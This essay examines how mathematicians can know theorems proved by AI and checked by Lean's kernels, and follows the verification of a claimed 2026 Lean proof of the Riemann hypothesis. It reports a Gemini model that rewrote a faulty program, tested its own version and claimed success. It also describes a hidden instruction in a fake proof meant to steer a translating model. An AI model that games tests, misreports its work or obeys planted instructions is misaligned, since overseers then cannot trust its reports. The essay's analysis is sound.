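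The same seems to be true of people, who also learn from examples. Tanswell and Berg reply that people share a biology and a culture and have a long history of agreeing about mathematics, whereas language models are already known to behave in strange ways. They therefore regard their doubt as specific to language models rather than as general scepticism. They compare trusting a model to trusting the Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers. Each round of the test uses a randomly chosen number, and a composite number passes a round with probability at most 1/4, so it passes ten rounds with probability at most 1/4^10, less than one in a million. People rely on the test even though passing it does not prove that a number is prime.

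This seems right about a model's unchecked output, but it doesn't apply to a kernel, whose rules people wrote in code instead of having a program infer them from examples. If a model's Lean proof includes the step 2 + 2 = 5 on line 1389, the kernel computes 4 and rejects the proof.

Tanswell and Berg argue that people would be bad at checking the model's prose instead, because they lose concentration when errors are rare. They describe mathematicians who check AI-written proofs as "reverse centaurs", the writer Cory Doctorow's term for people who assist a machine instead of using it as an assistant, such as a driver who has to watch a self-driving car and take over in an emergency. Experienced readers often concentrate on the main ideas and trust the routine passages, where a competent colleague seldom goes wrong, but a language model can go wrong anywhere, and its style gives no warning.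 Tao told Live Science that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible writers too, but that AI "has broken that signal."

Tanswell and Berg conclude that checking becomes harder as models improve. Each error may be harder to find, but that doesn't mean more errors get through. Suppose one proof in ten is wrong and a reader catches 90% of the wrong ones. She then misses an error in one proof in 100. If a better model gets only one proof in 1,000 wrong, and the reader, now bored, catches only half of those, she misses an error in one proof in 2,000.

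### Mistranslated proofs

If a language model translated its prose proofs into Lean, the kernel could do the tedious checking, but Tanswell and Berg think this moves the problem to the translation. If Lean rejects the formal proof, the error may be in the translation. If Lean accepts it, the model may still have made the theorem trivial, added an assumption or made the argument circular. A dishonest author could also hide an instruction in a fake proof that tells the translating model to output a formal proof of a simpler result. Anyone who reads the formal text to rule out these possibilities is again a reverse centaur, a human checking a machine's work.

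These are good objections to a system that translates the theorem and the proof together and reports only "valid" or "invalid". They don't apply once people have settled on the formal statement. Tanswell and Berg quote the computer scientist Talia Ringer, who wrote that a model's unreliability does not matter when it generates formal proofs of "theorems we have already stated".

Suppose the number theorist has written her statement in a separate file, and the model completely mistranslates the proof. If the kernel rejects the translation, she has lost only time. If a sound kernel accepts it, the translation proves her statement, even if it has nothing in common with the original argument. A trivial theorem, or the simpler result that the dishonest author wanted, would not match the statement in her file. An added assumption would appear in the list of axioms, and the kernel rejects a proof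 that cites the theorem it is meant to prove. Tanswell and Berg say that a chain of justification is only as strong as its weakest link, but her reason for believing the theorem doesn't depend on the accuracy of the translation, so a bad translation doesn't weaken it.

Their objection still holds for refereeing, because a referee wants to know whether the *published* argument is correct, and the formal proof may have repaired or replaced it. The referee learns even less from a rejection. The reply also depends on people keeping control of the statement. The essay on adversarial robustness reports that when its authors asked an early version of Google's Gemini to write a test for a deliberately faulty sorting program, the model rewrote the program correctly, ran the test on the new version and said that it had passed.

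### Proofs that a reader can take over

Kenny Easwaran explains differently why the Miller–Rabin test is not a proof. In 2009 he proposed that a proof must be transferable, meaning that a relevant expert will become convinced of the conclusion just by considering each step. Weatherall and Wolfson (2024), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, quote his summary that a proof lets readers reach knowledge "without relying on the testimony of the author". The record of a Miller–Rabin test does not do this. For example, 2047 is composite (23 × 89) but passes with base 2, so a reader who sees only that result has to trust that nobody chose the base because 2047 would pass.

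A formal proof is transferable in principle. Each line either follows from earlier ones or doesn't, no matter how somebody selected the text, and this is what is right about the de Bruijn criterion. In practice nobody can consider millions of steps. Tanswell and Berg have the same doubt about the four color theorem, although they joke that its 1,482 configurations can't be beyond human patience, since the mobile game Candy Crush Saga has 17,495 levels. (A single configuration can involve 199,291 colourings.)

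The number theorist has a transferable proof on her disk, but her belief rests on the kernel's verdict, which is not transferable. Like the record of a Miller–Rabin test, the verdict is weaker evidence if somebody tried many candidates and showed her the one that passed, even though this selection doesn't affect whether the proof is valid.

### Knowing that a theorem is true and understanding why

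In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis criticized a plan to prove computer programs correct. They argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read its proof, criticize it, simplify it and use its ideas elsewhere. Nobody, they said, would do this with the long, dull formal proofs that program verification required, so those proofs would lack what makes ordinary ones convincing.

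DeMillo and Lipton renewed the argument in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), after OpenAI published 722 manuscripts claiming full or partial solutions to 372 open problems on 6 October. According to OpenAI, Lean had verified 162 of them. Tanswell and Berg's worries about prose apply fully to the other 560. OpenAI soon withdrew and revised several manuscripts because of errors.

DeMillo and Lipton stress that definitions need human scrutiny. According to Euler's formula, a solid with V vertices, E edges and F flat faces satisfies V − E + F = 2. A cube does, since 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but for a solid shaped like a picture frame the result is 0. Mathematicians spent about a century studying counterexamples before they worked out which solids the formula covers.

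They are less careful about software. They say one has to trust the language model's reasoning, although the kernel's check makes this unnecessary. They also attribute the Collatz failure to blind spots that nanoda shared with the official kernel, whereas Lean's release notes describe the two bugs as unrelated. Their warning about libraries is more persuasive. If a false lemma entered a shared formal library, anyone could use it to prove anything. Errors in journals do less damage, because a mathematician who derived an absurd result would look for the mistake instead of publishing it.

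Finally, they suppose that the statement and the software are perfect, and ask what use a proof is if nobody can read it. It conveys one bit, "verified" or "not verified", and a graduate student can't learn a technique from it. They conclude that such a proof has practically no value. This goes too far, because if the number theorist has proved "if p, then q", that one bit about p allows her to conclude q. DeMillo and Lipton note that conditional results are interesting whether or not the condition holds, but she may still want to know whether q is true.

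They are right that she doesn't understand why p is true. In 1999 the philosopher Yehuda Rav imagined an oracle that could determine whether any mathematical statement is true. He thought it would end mathematics, because people develop new methods and concepts by searching for proofs. Weatherall and Wolfson similarly argue that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to be valuable, since a correct proof of an isolated, uninteresting statement contributes nothing and some incorrect proofs have been exceptionally fruitful. In a lecture on 9 October, reported in The Indian Express's *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, Tao called problem-solving a means to broader ends and said that blindly optimizing it further would harm mathematics. These are good reasons to want more than a verified proof, but not to doubt that the theorem is true.

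But understanding does make knowledge more robust. Buzzard's *Discussion* (2025), an online thread, concerns the mathematician Emily Riehl's proposal that AI-written mathematics should count as proof only if it comes with both a readable text and a formal verification. Timothy Chow first objected that the origin of a properly vetted argument shouldn't matter. He later became more sympathetic, but worried that people would hide their use of AI to avoid months of formalization. Riehl answered that she was deliberately setting a higher standard for AI, because the evidence for a human proof goes beyond the written text. People can often supply a missing argument, and when a written proof contains a mistake, the theorem is often true anyway.

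A fake proof that exploits a soundness bug leaves nothing to repair. If it works by proving False, the same trick would prove the opposite theorem equally well. A mathematician who understands why her theorem holds can often fix an error in her proof, but the number theorist would have to start again.

She may not have to stay in that position. Eric Vergo pointed out in the thread that AI systems can store every failed attempt and change of strategy. Tao agreed that such records can be valuable. In his work with AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, he had found the intermediate attempts in some ways more interesting than the final results. If people study these records or the formal proof and find an argument short enough to follow, the number theorist can work through it and know the theorem as its readers do, whether a person or an AI found it first.

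## The Riemann hypothesis proof, check by check

The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that every nontrivial zero of the Riemann zeta function (every zero except −2, −4, −6 and so on) has real part 1/2. The zeta function ζ(s) is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … when the real part of s is greater than 1, and it extends to every complex number except 1. People had plenty of evidence for the hypothesis before anyone proved it. *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026) mentions a database of more than 103 billion nontrivial zeros, all with real part 1/2.

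On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge posted a four-page note and a Lean archive in 14 parts. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers who unpacked the archive counted 175,187 files, or modules, with about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. The note describes the mathematics only in fragments, and in it Alpöge admits that he has not mastered large parts of the argument. So although the number theorist would begin with the author's reasoning in an ordinary paper, here she has to begin with the formal statement.

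### What the archive claims to prove

Two of the 175,187 modules contain the whole claim, as an online map of the archive, *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains. One defines four propositions that extend the hypothesis to Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of ζ. The other proves those four and Mathlib's own `RiemannHypothesis` by citing theorems from the remaining modules. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who kept the fullest public record of the checks, quotes Mathlib's definition. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives it as a single line, which has these parts:

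| Part of the definition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `s : ℂ` | s is any complex number |
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | s is a zero of ζ |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | s is not −2, −4, −6 or any later number in that series |
| `s ≠ 1` | s is not 1 |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of s is 1/2 |

None of the traps from the earlier examples is present. The fraction 1/2 is set equal to a real number, so Lean interprets it as one half rather than 0. The condition s ≠ 1 excludes the one point where ζ is undefined but Lean assigns it a value, as it does for 1/0.

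The reader still has to know that `riemannZeta` is the zeta function. Mathlib proves that it equals the usual sum when the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties, so anyone who knows complex analysis can conclude from these two theorems that `riemannZeta` is the zeta function. The definition is also older than the proof, as Loeffler and Stoll's paper confirms, so nobody fitted it to the proof.

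Someone also had to confirm that Alpöge's theorem uses this definition and not a similar-looking one. Volunteers wrote a challenge file that states the five theorems and imports only Mathlib. Comparator and a separate comparison mode of con-leche both matched the archive's theorems to those in the file. Sutherland also found that the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files in his build were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones. The number theorist can conclude that nobody redefined ζ along the way, assuming that the comparison programs worked.

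Maier mentions a result that offers a way round the definition of ζ altogether. In 1984 Guy Robin proved on paper that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to an inequality about σ(n), the sum of the divisors of n:

σ(n) < e^γ · n · ln(ln n) for every n > 5040

Here γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. For n = 10,080, the left side is 39,312 and the right side is about 39,878. Volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formalization to prove this inequality in Lean, and the resulting proof passed Comparator. A reader who distrusts Mathlib's definition of ζ can read the inequality instead, which contains nothing more advanced than a logarithm, and then use Robin's theorem to derive the Riemann hypothesis from it.

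### The axioms and the rebuilds

All five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Their proofs therefore contain no gaps, no earlier results that Alpöge merely assumed, and no answers from compiled code. Using compiled code would have been a risk because Sutherland built the archive with Lean 4.33.1, one of the versions in which compiled code could produce a false axiom. The kernel carried out the proof's heavy calculations by its own rules.

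According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, the company Axiom Math announced on 29 November that it had extended the method to the zeta functions of certain number fields. Its formal proof uses three additional axioms, which stand for theorems in the literature. The extension won't be as well supported as the original until someone compares each axiom with the theorem it stands for.

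A program in the source can forge the axiom list, so Comparator repeated this check on the exported proof. For this step, the number theorist now has to assume only that Comparator read the export correctly.

The dozens of people who rebuilt the archive all got the same export. Maier reports that one of these builds ran in a sandbox without network access, and one module compiles slightly differently each time without changing the exported proof. The matching exports make random hardware errors unlikely and are good evidence that the file comes from Alpöge's source. But they are not evidence against a bug in Lean, because all the builders used Lean.

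Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, checked the proof himself using the archive that Alpöge had published. He reports that he compiled every module, listed the axioms and ran two kernels, all without errors (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

Both Sutherland and Rubinstein ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude had also found the proof and written con-leche and its correctness proof, though it did not write nanoda. An agent can misreport a run, and a reader could reasonably be uneasy that one company's models were involved in so many steps. However, Sutherland published his logs, the exported file and the commands he used, so anyone can repeat his check without Claude.

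### Which kernels accepted the proof

The exported proof is about 62 gigabytes, ten times the size of Mathlib. The table combines Sutherland's record from the evening of 20 November with Maier's account of the morning of 22 November.

| Program | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | The compiled modules, one by one | Accepted all 175,187 |
| Lean's official kernel | The full export | Still running on 22 November |
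| nanoda | The full export | Accepted it after 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche, newest version | The full export | Accepted it after about 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| con-leche and con-ron, as shipped with Lean 4.36.0 | The full export | Declined it |
| con-ron, in a later run | The full export | Accepted it |
| lean4lean | The compiled modules, one by one | Accepted all 175,187, five of them only with a higher step limit |

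The shipped versions of con-leche and con-ron gave no verdict because they did not support one inductive type that the proof uses. A newer version of con-leche accepted the file, but the number theorist must also make the small assumption that con-leche's correctness proof covers that version.

Checking the proof with several kernels was particularly important because some of the archive's code skips the checks that Lean normally makes before the kernel sees a definition, which leaves the kernel as the only safeguard there. The fake disproof of the Collatz conjecture skipped them too. Skipping these checks also has innocent uses, and Breitner writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody had asked it to. That record is short, and the fact that nanoda and con-leche accepted this proof is much stronger evidence that it doesn't rely on such a bug.

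The number theorist learns from these runs that the theorem follows from the axioms by Lean's rules, unless several programs all made errors on this file. She still assumes that the computers ran the programs correctly and that Lean's logic is consistent. Consistency is enough to infer the truth of a statement like Robin's inequality from its proof.

### The joint statement, and a much shorter proof

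On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct. Their statement, reprinted in full in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), goes through four criteria from a blog post of 12 November: the formal statement is right, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid. The post appeared eight days before the announcement, so nobody chose the criteria to suit this proof. But two of the organisations behind the declaration, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, were vouching partly for their own software. They know it better than anyone and a mistake would badly embarrass them, but Sutherland's and Rubinstein's records are valuable because they come from outside.

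The statement lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export, but a day later Maier still listed that run as unfinished. The Lean developers may have completed a run of their own, or they may have counted the check of the compiled modules, which uses the same kernel but reads files that a malicious author could have corrupted. The discrepancy hardly affects the case for the theorem, because other kernels had checked the export, but someone who knows of the checks only from reports can't tell which explanation is right.

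The question lost most of its importance four days later, on 25 November, when Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. It was about 76,000 lines long, less than half a percent of the original's length. Rubinstein ran Comparator on it with all six kernels shipped with Lean, including the official one, and after five hours all had accepted it. His cluster did not allow the sandbox, but Sutherland's runs inside one gave the same result.

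The shorter proof is limited additional evidence. It follows the original argument, so it isn't a second discovery, and a trick at the heart of that argument could have survived the rewriting. But the rewriting would have removed any trick hidden in the other 99.5% of the code. It also made the proof short enough for people to read. The original had 17 million lines, too many for any group to read, while the new version has 76,000. At forty lines to a page, that is about 1,900 pages, which a determined group of specialists could read.

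### What people can follow so far

The outline of the argument is already fairly clear. The number of primes up to x differs from a smooth estimate, and each zero of ζ contributes a wave to the difference. A zero with real part β produces a wave whose height grows like x^β. Ignoring constant factors, at x = 10^20 a zero with β = 0.7 would produce a wave of height around 10^14, ten thousand times the height of about 10^10 from a zero on the critical line, where β = 1/2. According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the hard part of the proof gives a bound just above x^(1/2) for a weighted sum over primes, on intervals that start arbitrarily far along the number line. A zero with real part greater than 1/2 would produce a wave that exceeds this bound, so no such zero exists. The nontrivial zeros come in pairs, s and 1 − s, so a zero to the left of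 the line would have a partner to the right, which the bound also rules out.

On 2 December Olga Holtz of Berkeley published a short version of the deduction from the ceiling to the hypothesis. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) needs the ceiling only as an average over the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on. Holtz states that she does not derive the arithmetic bound itself. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) reports that she wrote the six-page note with help from ChatGPT.

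Someone who works through those six pages knows by reasoning that *if* the bound holds, the Riemann hypothesis is true. They still need the Lean proof for the bound, and must confirm that the proof contains this bound and not a similar one. Their knowledge of the hypothesis therefore remains partly empirical, but they now take a single inequality on trust instead of the whole theorem.

The longer explanations are less finished. Rubinstein's 265-page draft, written with Claude, Codex and Gemini, reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses but proves none of them outright. srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a* reports that a team in Zagreb under Siniša Slijepčević, also relying heavily on AI, has produced what seems to be the first prose account of the entire proof. Root.cz lists two more accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, and notes that no independent person has fully reviewed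 them. No kernel has checked any of these texts, so they add very little to the case for the theorem until people read them. A patient reader could eventually use them to follow the argument instead of relying on the machine's result.

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete draft of a different proof, which he had worked on for almost twelve years without AI. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, which reprints a newspaper article, reports that his former supervisor, Brian Conrad, considers the proof credible and free of major gaps. Masullo himself said the draft was not fit for submission. If the proof is correct, readers will be able to know that the theorem is true without relying on a computer.

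### Three people who believe the theorem

Suppose the number theorist, a colleague and a neighbour all believe the Riemann hypothesis for different reasons. The number theorist has read the formal statement and Sutherland's record but has run none of the checks. Her colleague ran them, and her neighbour read about them in the newspaper.

The colleague read the statement, downloaded the 7.7-gigabyte export and ran con-leche on a machine with the roughly 50 gigabytes of memory it needs. To justify accepting the theorem, he can explain what it means from his own understanding, but he also has to cite what his computer printed, which is an empirical premise. Unless he has worked through the correctness proof of con-leche, he has to cite the program's reputation too. But he doesn't need to believe anything that Alpöge, Anthropic or Sutherland said about the proof. If Sutherland had put a fake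 file on his website, con-leche should have rejected it.

The number theorist understands the statement as well as her colleague does, and this part of her justification is a priori. She relies on testimony for the rest. She has not run a kernel herself, so she believes that con-leche accepted the proof because people reported it. The testimony is excellent, since mathematicians at different institutions published logs that anyone can test, and a rejection by any serious kernel would have been major news. Still, ten people reporting the same result from the same program protect her against a liar or a broken computer, but not against a bug in that program.

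The number theorist also has to weigh her experts' confidence carefully. On the first day, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard put his own at 98 or 99 percent and warned that people must make sure Lean is proving what they want it to prove. Sutherland told *Scientific American*, in a remark Maier quotes, that the chance of anything "fishy" was approximately zero. The number theorist has addressed Maynard's worry herself by reading the definition, but she depends on Sutherland for the other possible failures, which she can't address that way.

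Her neighbour depends on testimony even for what the theorem is. In *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*, the journalist Singal (2026) tells his readers that it concerns the distribution of prime numbers and declines to go further. Someone who has read only that can know that mathematicians have proved something called the Riemann hypothesis. They probably don't know the hypothesis itself, because they couldn't say what would be different if it were false. They may also get its scope wrong, since headlines about the "generalized" hypothesis can easily suggest that the proof covers every function mathematicians associate with that name, when the archive covers only Dirichlet L-functions.

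The reports reach the neighbour through several people. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026), for example, quotes *The Guardian*, which relied on experts, who relied on programs. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) describes explaining the result on BBC Radio 4. His listeners heard about it directly from a mathematician, which put them one step closer to the source than most newspaper readers.

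Such chains can pass on errors. Alpöge's note mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 23 November he called this a joke and apologized, yet MeteoWeb repeated the figure as fact in December. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* states that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs at once. This omits two other possibilities, a wrong definition and a contradiction in the axioms. Both are very unlikely here, but readers would not learn from that statement that they had to be ruled out.

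The neighbour's grounds also changed over one weekend while the proof stayed the same. In *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, Hindustan Times said it was too early to be definite. After the joint statement, the newspaper described the Lean check's result as the nearest thing to confirmation that anyone could offer for now. A reader of both articles was right to become more confident, but had learned only that certain people now vouched for the proof.

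There was also testimony against the proof. A woman who describes herself as a physics graduate student announced a potentially fatal flaw on the first day, and after the joint statement she insisted that the code did not prove the Riemann hypothesis. Singal describes how accounts with large followings spread her claims. Conrad called it outrageous that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand. That is a complaint about conduct, but it can sound like doubt about the theorem.

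The number theorist can answer part of such a challenge by reasoning, because she has read the definition and knows that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis. Her colleague can answer nearly all of it by running the check again. The neighbour can only compare the critics' credentials with those of the people who checked the proof. Even on Burge's early view, a hearer who has to cite such evidence does not know the theorem a priori. The neighbour's belief is therefore entirely empirical, but it is probably still knowledge, because the reports are true and come from people in a position to know.

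A cautious neighbour might wait for the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution and still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. According to unwire.hk, its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years after publication, and general acceptance by mathematicians. Posting a note on a personal website doesn't begin the two-year wait. The wait gives critics time to find mistakes, so the institute's eventual decision would be good evidence, but it would still be testimony.

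### The unit distance counterexample

Mathematicians relied on other people for theorems long before Lean. In May 2026 they checked another striking AI result, a counterexample to a conjecture of Paul Erdős, in the traditional way. They rewrote the argument in a form they could follow, and read it. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. In 1946 Erdős found that a suitable grid gives slightly more than n such pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. More precisely, for any fixed δ > 0, the number of pairs should stay below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough. The counterexample exceeds that bound for some fixed δ and arbitrarily large n.

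Those readers need no premise about a program to know that Erdős was wrong. Everyone else takes their word for it, so the two cases look much the same to the neighbour with the newspaper. But the reports in May originally came from people who had followed the argument and could defend any step of it, while those in November came from computers that had accepted a file. This doesn't make the May result more certain, because careful readers overlook errors that a kernel would catch. It does mean that a mathematician who no longer wanted to take her colleagues' word for it in May could read what they had read. If the number theorist had tried the same in November, she would only have replaced their report with a computer's.
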